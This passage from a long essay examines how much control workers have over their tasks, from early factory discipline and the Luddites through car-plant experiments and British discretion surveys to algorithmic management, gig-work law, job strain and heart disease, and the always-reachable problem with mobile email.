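The evidence on pay is Clark's strongest. Factory workers earned about 60 per cent more a week than independent workers using the same techniques, and about 17 per cent more for each unit they produced. If w is weekly pay and θ is pay per unit, the amount a person produces in a week is:

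h = w / θ

Dividing 1.6 by 1.17 gives about 1.37, so factory workers did roughly a third more work. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who took a factory job, and some may arise because home workers often farmed as well. Clark therefore also cites early twentieth-century experiments in which the same people worked under different rules. In one, eight workers on piece rates produced 7.6 per cent more on days when they had to keep silent, though they greatly disliked those days.

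It is harder to show that workers wanted someone to make them work this hard. Clark admits that a mill could have set a high weekly quota and let people choose their hours. He suggests they might have missed the quota for the same reason dieters fail, which is that each small delay seems to make no difference. He calls this speculation. Owners may instead have wanted more effort than workers would have chosen even with perfect self-control. The fines fit either explanation. A worker who came five minutes late typically lost two hours' pay. Clark estimates that keeping the mill open so that people could come an hour late would have cost each latecomer only about nine minutes' pay, even if just a tenth of the workforce did it.

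Clark also points to competition between employers. A cotton worker in Manchester in 1838 could walk to at least a hundred mills. But by the middle of the century every textile factory had fixed hours and strict rules, so a worker could easily leave one mill but could not escape the discipline by moving to another. Many of the earliest factory workers had not made a bargain. Galbi (1997), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, finds that the first cotton mills employed mostly children, because adults without factory experience were relatively unproductive.

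On this evidence, Landes was right that hand-operated factories could rarely compete, and Clark best explains why owners of expensive machines paid extra for discipline. Marglin's claim is too broad, though the water frame shows that owners did sometimes steer a technology towards the factory. Adult workers got higher pay in return for accepting discipline, but that doesn't show how many would have kept their freedom if a mill had offered it.

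### What the Luddites objected to

Some textile workers at the time judged a machine by who owned it. Berg quotes a petition from around the time of the 1779 riots in Lancashire, which complained that while spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", Arkwright's machines were generally in the hands of the rich. Rioters that year attacked ten factories, targeting Arkwright's machines and the larger jennies. A small jenny fitted in a cottage, and many home workers had done well out of it, although it ruined hand spinners in farming districts.

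The Luddites, who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817, were also selective. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, Smith describes them as skilled workers who wanted higher wages and opposed shearing frames and mechanical looms that threatened their craft. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked on frames for generations. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour, not to machinery as such.

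Parliament had outlawed unions in 1799 and 1800, which left these workers with few legal ways to bargain. Historians have called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". It was a way for workers to be heard, though a violent one that extended to murder. The government sent in thousands of soldiers and in 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 it hanged seventeen Luddites at York within a week for an attack on a mill and the killing of a manufacturer.

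### When one technology allowed more than one arrangement

The historian David Noble thought he had found a clear case of employers choosing a machine for the control it gave them. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he described two methods that engineers in the United States developed after the Second World War to automate machine tools. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the tool's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on a tape, which the machinist loaded. Both methods produced parts automatically, but record-playback depended on the machinist's skill and left him in charge of the program.

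Industry adopted numerical control. Noble argued that managers liked it partly because it moved programming off the shop floor, and that the US Air Force decided the outcome by paying for much of its development. The Air Force also had a technical reason, since aircraft parts had complicated curved surfaces that a machinist could hardly have cut by hand for the tape to record. Noble's argument is more convincing for ordinary workshops making simpler parts. Even there, managers often still needed skilled operators, because programs contained mistakes and tools wore down. So an alternative existed, but firms used it too little for anyone to know how well it would have worked.

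Two car plants allow a better comparison because both produced cars for several years. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. They rehired many of the old workers, who had been known for absenteeism and wildcat strikes, and recognised the same union. They kept the assembly line, and most jobs still took about a minute. But teams of workers timed their own jobs and wrote the standard methods, and anyone could pull a cord to stop the line when something went wrong. Absenteeism dropped sharply and quality improved.

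Paul Adler, who studied the plant, concluded that people mind standardised work much less when they help set the standards. Taylor had insisted that only managers should set them. NUMMI's workers gained a share in the planning, but once a team had agreed on a method, each member had to follow it minute by minute.

Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in western Sweden built cars without an assembly line. It opened in 1989, when Swedish manufacturers were struggling to find people willing to do assembly work. Each small team built whole cars, which stood still while the team worked, and a worker's sequence of tasks could last a couple of hours. Team members could vary their pace during the day and learned to build far more of the car than workers at NUMMI did.

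Adler and Robert Cole compared the plants in 1993 and preferred NUMMI. It needed far fewer hours of labour per car, and they argued that its detailed standards made it easier to spot an improvement and pass it on. Christian Berggren, a Swedish researcher, replied that they had compared Toyota's mature system with a plant only a few years old. He said that by the end Uddevalla had caught up with Volvo's conventional factory in Gothenburg and was still improving. He also thought Adler and Cole played down how intense and repetitive the work at NUMMI remained.

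Volvo closed Uddevalla in 1993, before anyone could see who was right. The company's sales had collapsed and it had more factories than it needed. Uddevalla was easy to give up because it was small and only assembled cars, while the bodies came from Gothenburg. Berggren blamed these circumstances and company politics for the closure. Adler and Cole doubted that the plant could have competed for long anyway. NUMMI lasted until 2010, but it too closed for reasons that had little to do with how it organised work. General Motors pulled out during its bankruptcy, and Toyota did not want to carry on alone.

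The technology of car assembly evidently allowed workers very different amounts of discretion. The arrangement that gave them the most may still have put a plant at risk, since a plant that needs more hours per car is vulnerable when sales fall. The workers at Uddevalla decided more about their day than almost any other car workers in the world, but they had no power to stop Volvo from closing the plant.

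### Did most jobs lose skill?

Adler (2003), in *Towards Collaborative Interdependence*, quotes a man whose father upholstered early Cadillacs. The father drew his own patterns, cut and sewed the cloth, and tied the springs. Then cutting machines, sewing machines and men who only tied springs took over these tasks, until "he lost all the components of his trade". Adler does not doubt the story, but he points out that it leaves out the unskilled labourers who worked beside such craftsmen, and the machine operators, technicians and clerks who came later. Many later workers had less skill than the upholsterer but more than the labourers.

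Better evidence comes from a survey that the US Department of Labor carried out in the 1890s and published in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*. For hundreds of products, investigators listed every operation needed to make the same article by hand and by machine, who did each one and how long it took. The economists Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode have used the survey to trace individual tasks from hand to machine production. A hand worker typically carried out many of the steps, while a factory worker did one or a few. Their work broadly supports the view that factories replaced craftsmen with less skilled operatives. But machine production also created tasks that the hand method had not needed, such as tending the steam engine. The survey covers only the making of particular products, so it is less useful for judging work across the whole economy.

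In a 2014 study, Lawrence Katz and Margo found that the share of craftsmen in nineteenth-century manufacturing fell, while the shares of unskilled workers and white-collar staff rose. That is close to what Braverman described. Across the whole economy, though, the share of low-skilled jobs fell between 1850 and the early twentieth century, the share of skilled manual jobs held steady, and white-collar work grew. That means many people who took dull factory jobs would otherwise have been labourers, often on farms.

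White-collar work kept growing after that. Adler reports that American manufacturers employed 10 non-production workers for every 100 production workers in 1899, and 33 in 1980. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to 57 per cent in 1950, yet extra schooling still raised earnings. Adler suggests that if employers had used diplomas only to sort applicants, the gain in earnings would probably have shrunk as diplomas became common.

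Braverman argued that managers divide up office work just as they divide up manual work, so a typist or filing clerk might have no more say over the work than a machine operator. The growth of clerical jobs is therefore weak evidence against him by itself. The growth of professional and technical jobs is harder for him to explain, because by the late twentieth century they employed too many people to count as a small elite. Sallaz (2014), in *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, adds that Braverman overlooked how hard it is to standardise services.

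Foster cites a study co-written by Erik Olin Wright showing that jobs with little autonomy became more common in the United States during the 1960s. But when Wright later examined the 1970s, he found the opposite trend. Braverman was right about many crafts and about what Taylor and his followers wanted, but his argument was much less accurate as a forecast for most workers.

### Does automation give some control back?

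Ten years before Braverman, the sociologist Robert Blauner proposed a more hopeful pattern. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he compared American workers in printing, textiles, car-making and chemicals. By alienation he meant, among other things, feeling powerless over the work and finding no purpose in it. Printers, who still practised a craft, felt little of it, and workers on the car line felt the most. Alienation was lower than on the car line in the automated chemical plants, where workers watched over a continuous process, walked around the plant and had quiet hours until something went wrong. Blauner concluded that alienation follows an upside-down U, rising as industry mechanises and falling as it automates.

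The result agrees with what Mann and Hoffman heard from workers in the automated power plant. But Blauner compared different industries at one time, and car factories don't eventually turn into chemical works. Process plants also employ few people, so they can do little for the average worker. And chemical plants had plenty of bad jobs. In the 1970s, Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon found that many of the men at one British works spent their shifts filling and loading heavy bags.

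Blauner also relied heavily on surveys of job satisfaction, which Braverman distrusted. But Blauner wrote that the typical worker was "probably satisfied and self-estranged", so he knew that people could be satisfied with a job that gave them very little. James Bright, who studied automated factories in the 1950s, found that the skill a job required often rose early in mechanisation, then fell as machines took over more of the adjusting and checking. A worker in an automated plant could therefore have an easier day while understanding less of what was happening there.

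Duncan Gallie tested Blauner's argument more directly in the 1970s by comparing BP oil refineries in Britain and France that used nearly the same technology. If automation itself reconciled people to their work, the two groups of workers should have felt much the same, but the French were far more hostile to management. Gallie traced the difference to how managers in each country used their authority and dealt with the unions. British managers negotiated over how the refinery ran, while French managers kept most of those decisions to themselves.

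## Do workers today have more or less say over their tasks?

Duncan Gallie, who compared the British and French refineries, later helped run a series of surveys that has tracked working life in Britain since 1986. On the surveys' main measure of discretion, British employees have far less say over their tasks than in the early 1990s. Surveys elsewhere show more mixed results, and it is unclear how much of the British decline comes from technology.

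### Britain since 1992

Interviewers for the Skills and Employment Survey ask employees how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues (2025) score each answer from one to four, with four for "a great deal" and three for "a fair amount". They average the four scores, round the result, and classify anyone who reaches four as having high task discretion.

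This is a demanding standard. Suppose a nurse answers "a great deal" to two questions and "a fair amount" to the other two. Her average is 3.5, which presumably rounds up to four. If she changes one "a great deal" to "a fair amount", her average falls to 3.25 and she no longer meets the standard, although she still has considerable say. A small change in many people's answers can therefore produce a large change in the share of workers who meet it.

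By this measure, 62 per cent of employees had high task discretion in 1992, 44 per cent in 2012 and 34 per cent in 2024. The share fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, stayed at a similar level until 2012, and then fell almost steadily. Between 2017 and 2024 it fell most among carers, sales staff and associate professionals such as technicians. It fell more among women than men, partly because so many women work in caring and sales. People in highly skilled jobs still had much more discretion than those in low-skilled jobs, but it fell by about the same amount in both groups.

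Employers do not seem to have given these decisions to teams instead of individuals. In an article for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, Gallie reports that the share of employees working in teams rose from 43 per cent in 2001 to 62 per cent in 2024. But most teams had little control over their own work, and the share of employees in teams with significant influence over their tasks fell from 22 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2024.

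Employees also had little voice in wider decisions. In 2024, 74 per cent said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28 per cent thought they had much influence over decisions affecting their work. That was down from 37 per cent in 2001, even though meetings had become more common. About half of employees saw the meetings mainly as a way for managers to pass information down.

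Unions may have gained some influence over how work is organised. Alan Felstead, who also works on the survey, reports in WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table* that 51 per cent of union members thought their union had a great or fair amount of such influence, up from 42 per cent in 2001. But most British employees do not belong to a union.

### How far can the British figures be trusted?

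The 2024 figures come from face-to-face interviews with 2,824 people. A simple random sample of that size would give a figure of 34 per cent a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The real margin is somewhat larger, because the researchers interviewed up to two people at an address and the trend covers only employees aged 20 to 60. Even so, chance alone can hardly explain the ten-point fall since 2012.

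A bigger worry is that only 32 per cent of the people selected took part. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response by sex, age and occupation, but two care workers of the same sex and age may still have very different jobs. The survey would overstate discretion if people with rigid schedules were harder to interview, and understate it if people with interesting jobs were less willing to give up an evening.

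People may also have come to expect more say, as Tannenbaum's clerks probably did. A graduate may answer "a fair amount" where an older colleague with the same freedom would say "a great deal". This could explain some of the decline, but it is hard to see why expectations would have risen quickly in the 1990s, stopped rising for a decade and then started again.

The survey doesn't show that technology caused the fall, and the timing gives little support to a simple version of that claim. The first drop came before smartphones and delivery apps. Discretion then held steady from 2001 to 2012, while computers and the internet spread through British workplaces. Software could still have contributed to the second fall, but so could tighter budgets after the financial crisis or a change in how managers were trained.

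### Europe and the United States

In the European Working Conditions Survey, an index of "skills and discretion" rose from about 53 points out of 100 in 2010 to 62 in 2024, according to first findings from Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that runs the survey. This seems at first to contradict the British survey. Eurofound interviewed more than 27,000 workers in the EU for the 2024 survey, but Britain did not take part.

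Besides discretion, the index also includes training, complex tasks and the use of computers, and workers did report more training and more chances to develop their skills. The questions most like the British ones ask whether workers can change the order, method or speed of their tasks. Eurofound changed the answer scale for all three, so the 2024 answers are not comparable with earlier ones. Discretion could therefore have fallen across Europe even though the index rose.

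Where the answers can be compared, they look more like Britain's. Fewer European workers than before said that their employer consulted them, involved them in improving how work was done, or let them apply their own ideas. Workers also have little say if they are afraid to ask for changes, even when their employer holds meetings. Eurofound asked about this fear for the first time. According to its highlights from the *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 25 per cent of women and 21 per cent of men would be afraid to ask for better working conditions.

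Europeans have gained more control over when they work. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that the share of employees who could adapt their hours within limits rose from 16 per cent in 2010 to 22 per cent in 2024, though employers still fixed the hours of about six in ten. An office worker may therefore be freer to leave early for a school play but have less say over her tasks.

The United States has no long series built on the same four questions. The General Social Survey has asked how much freedom people have to decide how to do their own work only since 2002, which leaves out the 1990s, when discretion fell quickly in Britain. The sociologist Michael Handel compared American surveys from 1989 and 1998 and found little change in how workers described most aspects of their jobs. American firms were hardly slower than British ones to buy computers, so his finding counts against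 the idea that new technology reduced discretion everywhere in those years.

### Why more skill can come with less discretion

British jobs have meanwhile become more skilled, at least as measured by the qualifications they require. Using the same survey, Davies, Felstead and colleagues show in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?* that 46 per cent of workers in 2024 would have needed a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from 20 per cent in 1986. The increase might only reflect employers asking for degrees more often. The share of workers who needed at least six months to learn their job well has stayed at around half since 1997, which suggests that jobs did not become harder as fast as entry requirements rose. But workers report using more computing and writing skills, and 9 per cent said in 2024 that they lacked opportunities to use what they knew, half the share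 in 2001.

Jobs that require more skill usually come with more discretion, so the growth in graduate jobs should have raised average discretion. Because it fell instead, many people must have lost discretion within the same kind of job.

In 1998 the government introduced a daily "literacy hour" in English primary schools, with fifteen minutes of reading or writing with the whole class, fifteen minutes on words and sentences, twenty minutes of group work, and ten minutes to sum up. It was not strictly compulsory, but most schools adopted it. Teachers still needed a degree and had to know a good deal about grammar and how children learn to read, but they had much less say over how to spend the hour.

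An employer can reduce workers' discretion without making their jobs simple. Procedures like the literacy hour specify how to do a task. Targets leave the method open but can still make some choices impractical. For example, a call-centre adviser who must finish each call within six minutes may know how to solve a difficult problem but not have time to do it. Monitoring makes workers stick to the rules even when a manager would probably allow an exception, because they know they may have to explain it later.

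Braverman expected workers to lose skill and discretion together, as Ford's mechanics largely did. The British figures suggest that employers can take over the planning and still need skilled people to carry it out. Karasek had already noticed skilled work with little discretion among lumber graders, and many more jobs may now be like this.

### How software manages a worker

Employers have used procedures and targets at least since Taylor's scientific management, but software lets them apply both continuously. Using software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers is called algorithmic management. The example here is an invented woman who picks orders in an online retailer's warehouse, but employers have used each of the methods described.

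A warehouse worker's handheld scanner shows her which item to fetch and where to find it. When she scans the item, the screen shows the next one. She does not choose the order of her tasks, and often she does not choose her route either.

Each scan also records the time, so her employer can track her pace continuously. In a December 2023 decision, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, described how an Amazon subsidiary used such records. One indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, a possible sign of carelessness. Another flagged any pause of ten minutes or more, and a third flagged shorter pauses. The scanner records show every stop, including those a foreman at Highland Park would have missed when he wasn't watching.

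The software then compares the picker's speed with a target, and she may get a warning if she keeps missing it. Lecher (2019), a reporter at The Verge, obtained documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore where the system could generate warnings and even dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system.

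If the picker thinks a warning is unfair, perhaps because a shelf was empty or the scanner lost its connection, she can complain to a manager. But to argue her case, she needs to know what the system recorded and how it set her target, and even the manager may not know.

A delivery courier appears to have more freedom because he can usually turn down an order or log off, but the platform has information he lacks. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) cites a study of Uber by Rosenblat and Stark, who found that the company limited drivers' autonomy by controlling information on prices, ratings and performance. A courier who can't see how the app ranks him may accept a bad order in case refusing it means he gets worse ones later. He also loses the work at once if the platform closes his account. Some workers interviewed by Human Rights Watch for *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker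 Protections* (2026) said that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs.

His freedom to choose his hours may also mean little if he can't do without the money he would lose by logging off. Workers told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working time waiting for orders without pay. The organisation also cites a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

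### How common is it, and does it reduce discretion?

The highest estimates come from employers. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that monitors the tone of phone calls. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

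These figures depend on a very broad definition, which counts a firm even if it only collects data on its workers and uses no AI. American firms were still clearly the heaviest users, with more than three-quarters of their managers reporting ten or more of the 15 tools. Firms in the European countries more often used software to instruct workers than to evaluate them. Only 35 per cent had a tool for evaluation, such as one that sets targets or rewards good performance.

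European workers report much less management by software than firms do. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17 per cent said that a computer program monitored their performance to at least some extent, 16 per cent that one allocated their tasks, and 10 per cent that one decided when they worked. The reports may differ because a firm can use scheduling software for one department of fifty people while its other five hundred employees never encounter it. Some workers may also not know that software is monitoring them.

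Managers seem to gain some of the control that workers lose. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers who used the tools thought their decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and autonomy. But 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's reasoning. So the picker's manager may have more power over her than before but be unable to explain why she got a warning.

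Researchers mostly find that workers have less autonomy under such systems. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a pattern of firms becoming more efficient while workers lose autonomy and well-being. More than 40 per cent of platform workers report invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features in their work, according to a Eurofound study described in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

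Most of this evidence cannot show how much difference the software made. Firms are most likely to install it where they have already divided the work into small, measurable tasks, so the picker might have had little discretion even with a paper list. A better study would follow workers before and after their employer introduced the software, and compare them with similar workers whose employers had not.

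How a firm uses the software probably matters too. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) distinguishes how tightly a system constrains and watches workers from how clear, predictable and open to challenge it is. Two warehouses could set the same hourly target, but only one might explain it and correct mistakes. Workers there would have more voice, though no more freedom over their pace.

The Social Europe opinion article *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting with workers improved their jobs without losing the productivity gains. Three firms is a small sample, but the result fits Adler's conclusion about NUMMI.

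### What the law now requires

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers work that people find through digital platforms, including driving, delivery, cleaning, care and translation. Many of these workers are officially self-employed, which leaves them without a minimum wage or sick pay. The European Commission estimates that about one in five of them should count as employees.

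The directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the platform is an employer. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform must then prove otherwise, and that actual practice counts for more than the wording of the contract. For people already working under a contract on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

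Other rules cover the software that platforms use to manage workers. Platforms may not dismiss a worker by algorithm alone, track people who are off duty, or process data about their emotional state. They must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and consult workers' representatives before making major changes. Workers can contest decisions. They can also ask a human to review significant ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. These rights mainly strengthen workers' voice, but a platform may still decide which courier gets an order and how long the trip should take.

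Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, although Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. A directive generally binds governments, not private companies, so a courier in a country that has not passed its own law usually cannot rely on it against a platform. The Commission can take late governments to court, where they risk fines. Some governments may be waiting, hoping that the EU will weaken the rules as employers' groups have asked.

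The directive does not cover the warehouse picker, because she has an ordinary job. EU law on data protection and AI gives her some rights, but an employer can respect her privacy and still set an unreasonable target, as argued in the Social Europe article. The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would extend rules on algorithmic management to ordinary workplaces.

Several American states regulate warehouse quotas. California's law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022 and requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and of the penalty for missing it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. A worker who thinks a quota did this can ask for 90 days of data on their own speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar laws.

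In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses proper notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine and said it did not use fixed quotas. Laws that require such notice have a weakness, because an employer can compare workers with one another without writing down a number they must all reach. Even where such a law applies, the employer still sets the quota, as General Motors did with its production standards.

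### Does low control damage the heart?

After Karasek's work on mental strain, other researchers asked whether demanding jobs with little control also cause heart disease. According to Gallie and colleagues' summary of the evidence, among people whose work is intense, those with low control have on average a 30 per cent higher risk of cardiac illness than those with high control.

*Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997), one of the best-known studies, followed more than 10,000 British civil servants who worked in London offices. Those with low control over their work at two points three years apart had 1.93 times the odds of newly reported heart disease compared with those who had high control both times. The researchers also found a higher risk when they used independent assessments of control instead of workers' own answers,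 so the result doesn't only reflect unhappy people describing both their jobs and their health more negatively.

A much larger analysis, *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (Kivimäki et al., 2012), found a smaller effect. It pooled data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European studies. People whose jobs combined high demands with low control had a 23 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease than everyone else. The increase was 43 per cent in studies with previously published results and 16 per cent in those without, which suggests that earlier publications had exaggerated the effect.

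About 12 in every 1,000 people in the pooled data had a first coronary event over an average of seven and a half years. A 23 per cent higher risk would mean fewer than three extra cases per 1,000 people in such jobs. If the jobs caused the extra risk, removing the strain would prevent about 3 per cent of cases.

Jobs with little control also tend to be badly paid, and poorer people have more heart disease for many other reasons. For example, they are more likely to smoke, and many had worse health as children. Bosma and colleagues found that differences in employment grade could not explain their result, and the higher risk remained in the pooled analysis after adjusting for socioeconomic position. But two clerks in the same grade may have grown up in very different homes, and these adjustments don't fully account for such differences.

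Macleod and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological Stress and Cardiovascular Disease*, studied a group of men in Scotland among whom the better-off reported more stress. Men who reported more stress also reported more chest pain, but they did not have more heart disease on objective measures. The study measured stress rather than control, so it doesn't directly refute the studies of control, but it does show how easily self-reported symptoms and social class can create a misleading link. Low control probably does some harm to the heart, but the true effect may well be smaller than 23 per cent.

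## Why do people stay reachable when they would rather not?

An employer or a platform sets the pace for warehouse pickers and couriers, but many professionals choose their own hours and still find they cannot stop working in the evening. This became a familiar problem in the early 2000s, when lawyers, bankers and consultants began carrying BlackBerrys, pocket devices for reading and sending email almost anywhere. Many answered email at night because it suited them, and other people came to count on it.

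### How a convenience became an obligation

*The Autonomy Paradox* (Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, 2013) studied professionals who used mobile email to manage their work. Each of them gained flexibility and peace of mind in the short term, and they thought of working anywhere and at any time as a sign of their independence. But together they raised what colleagues and clients expected of everyone, which reduced that independence by making it harder for all of them to disconnect.

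The evidence from Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates is qualitative. *Crackberries*, their early report on BlackBerry users, describes 69 interviews lasting between half an hour and two hours. They interviewed all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 12 other people in investment and eight spouses, and held another 22 interviews at a law firm. They had also begun going through a day or two of BlackBerry messages with the people who sent and received them.

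A lawyer, for example, might start taking her BlackBerry to dinner to check whether a deal is in trouble. When she finds nothing urgent, she enjoys the meal more. Many of these users described this kind of relief and did not think of the device as a leash.

Since a reply takes half a minute, the lawyer answers a few messages too. Her colleagues learn that she reads email at night, so they write to her then, and she comes to expect them to read theirs at night too. Users in the interviews expected others to have read a message within hours. Once most of the firm behaves this way, anyone who doesn't reply until morning seems to be neglecting their work. The lawyer now has more messages to check, so she checks more often. In *CrackBerrys*, a talk about one firm, Yates (2014) described users who kept in touch to avoid missing a crisis and over time could not disengage even on holiday. Some spouses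 woke at three in the morning to find their partners checking for messages.

The users noticed the pressure rising but thought their own use of the device had nothing to do with it. This may be why the habit was so hard to break. The lawyer feels the combined expectations of all her colleagues and overlooks her own small contribution to them.

It is less clear whether the users felt they had lost anything. In *The Autonomy Paradox*, a blog post on the paper, Kolb (2013) quotes its finding that professionals felt competent and in control rather than "frustrated or trapped". But Mazmanian told MIT News in 2007 that many of the people she spoke to felt trapped by the expectation that they would always be available. Both are probably true, since Yates found people who felt both controlled by the flood of messages and in control because they could choose not to answer. Some of these professionals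 may also have adjusted their values to fit the demand, as in Emerson's cost reduction. According to the paper, they explained their shrinking autonomy as necessary to be flexible and accountable.

### Who escaped it, and whom the interviews leave out

The same device can also give people more free time. *Understanding the BlackBerry* (Mazmanian, 2009) followed two groups at a footwear and clothing company for over three years after they received BlackBerrys. The company's lawyers constrained one another through constant access, while its travelling sales staff gained autonomy and personal time.

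The difference was partly in what people assumed about their colleagues. Mazmanian (2013), in *Avoiding the Trap of Constant Connectivity*, reports that one group avoided constant connectivity because its members shared an understanding that people handled email in different ways. If a salesman knows that one colleague answers at midnight and another never does, he can't infer from a late message what he ought to do. As with the car plants, people could organise work around the same technology in more than one way.

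Researchers have found the same pattern in other interviews with similar people. *Corporate smart phones* (Cavazotte, Lemos and Villadsen, 2014) describes a Brazilian law firm where new smartphones gave users a sense of autonomy while they became more and more connected to work. But interviews with professionals cannot show how common the pattern is, or how late these people would have worked without the device. Many of them worked long days anyway. In a survey reported in NCF's *Making time off predictable*, 94 per cent of 1,000 professionals worked at least 50 hours a week, and most spent another 20 to 25 hours monitoring their BlackBerrys outside the office.

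The interviews also can't show much about people with less power at work. A shop assistant whose manager texts her at nine in the evening to change tomorrow's shift does not gain flexibility from her phone, and she may lose hours if she ignores the text. Her boss is making demands on her evening, a problem that is older than the autonomy paradox and that a union can bargain over. A technician who is paid to be on call is in a different position, because he has at least agreed to be reachable for a set payment.

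### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why an office can get stuck. Ten colleagues each gain 2 points of standing by answering messages at night, perhaps because they look committed. Each person who answers also costs every other colleague 0.5 points, because the others now have to follow a conversation they would rather leave until morning. If k of her colleagues answer, a worker ends the night with 2 − 0.5k points if she answers too, and −0.5k if she does not:

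| Colleagues who answer | Her points if she answers | Her points if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 9 | −2.5 | −4.5 |

She does 2 points better by answering, whatever the others do. But if all ten answer, each ends with 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, whereas each would have 0 if nobody answered. They are in a collective trap, even though nobody in this office is addicted to email or mistaken about their own interests. Anyone who followed advice to be more disciplined would be worse off.

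A few people cannot easily improve their position by stopping together either. If five stop, each of them still has −2.5. At least six must stop before they gain anything, and even then each has only −2, while the four who carry on have 0.5. Each of the six would therefore be tempted to start again, so an agreement needs to cover most of the office and include a way to hold people to it.

The trap also depends on group size. In a team of four with the same costs, everyone who answers ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the habit benefits them. In practice, answering may also help a client or a colleague in trouble, which the example leaves out. If it helps enough, the office may be right to keep the habit.

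Chamakiotis, van Zoonen and Lee (2025), in *Managing Email Boundaries in a Boundaryless World*, similarly compare attention to a common pasture that everyone overgrazes, because each person sends messages when it is convenient and the recipients bear the burden. They also point out a problem with any simple rule. A father who leaves work at three to collect his children may want to catch up on email at ten at night. If the office bans email at that hour, he loses the flexibility that let him leave early, and if it doesn't, his messages may disturb colleagues who have finished for the day. No hour suits everyone on a team spread over several continents.

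### Experiments that changed the group's rule

People at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) believed they had to be available day and night to succeed. Leslie Perlow of Harvard Business School tried changing that expectation for whole teams, beginning with one team of six, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Each member would have a planned night off every week, and the team would meet weekly to work out how to make that possible. In one experiment described by Perlow and Porter (2009) in *Harvard Business Review*, consultants had to take the night off even if they didn't want it.

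It mattered that the time off was compulsory. According to Harvard Gazette's *If You Need to Work Better, Maybe Try Working Less* (2009), the research covered 12 teams, and Perlow said that "we had to practically force some professionals" to get away. This is what we would expect from the worked example. A consultant who asks for Tuesday evening off looks less committed than her colleagues, but one who is required to take it does not.

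PLANSPONSOR's *Enforced Time Off Has its Benefits* reports that after five months, consultants were more satisfied with their jobs and their work-life balance. The Harvard Crimson reports better communication and planning, and in some cases better service to clients. BCG later extended the scheme to hundreds of teams. These results are encouraging, but they come from teams that the researchers picked, in an office whose head strongly supported the idea. The weekly meeting may also have produced much of the benefit by itself, since it gave junior staff a regular chance to say that the work was badly planned. With only one night off, consultants also remained reachable on the others.

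Erin Kelly and Phyllis Moen led a stronger test in the technology division of a large American company. They randomly assigned 56 groups of employees and managers either to carry on as usual or to take part in a programme called STAR. In the STAR groups, managers learned to support employees' lives outside work. Teams discussed which of their habits helped the work, and members could then decide when and where to work. The researchers assigned groups rather than individuals because one person can hardly change an expectation the rest of the team still holds.

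Employees in STAR had clearly more control over their schedules and more support from supervisors, according to results published in 2014. Conflict between work and family fell modestly. The researchers found no sign of the longer hours that the autonomy paradox might have led them to expect. Later papers from the trial reported less burnout and fewer resignations. Most of the outcomes were self-reported, and the participants were well-paid technical staff, so a warehouse or a hospital might not get the same results.

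BCG took away the choice to stay reachable one night a week, while STAR gave people more choices, but both changed what a whole team expected. Employees didn't control either arrangement. After a merger, new management ended STAR at the company Kelly and Moen studied, despite evidence that it worked.

### Laws on the right to disconnect

Governments have tried to change expectations for whole countries. France adopted a right to disconnect in 2016, effective January 2017. Companies with at least 50 employees must negotiate with unions over the use of digital tools outside working hours. If they cannot agree, the employer must draw up a charter. The law does not forbid after-hours emails.

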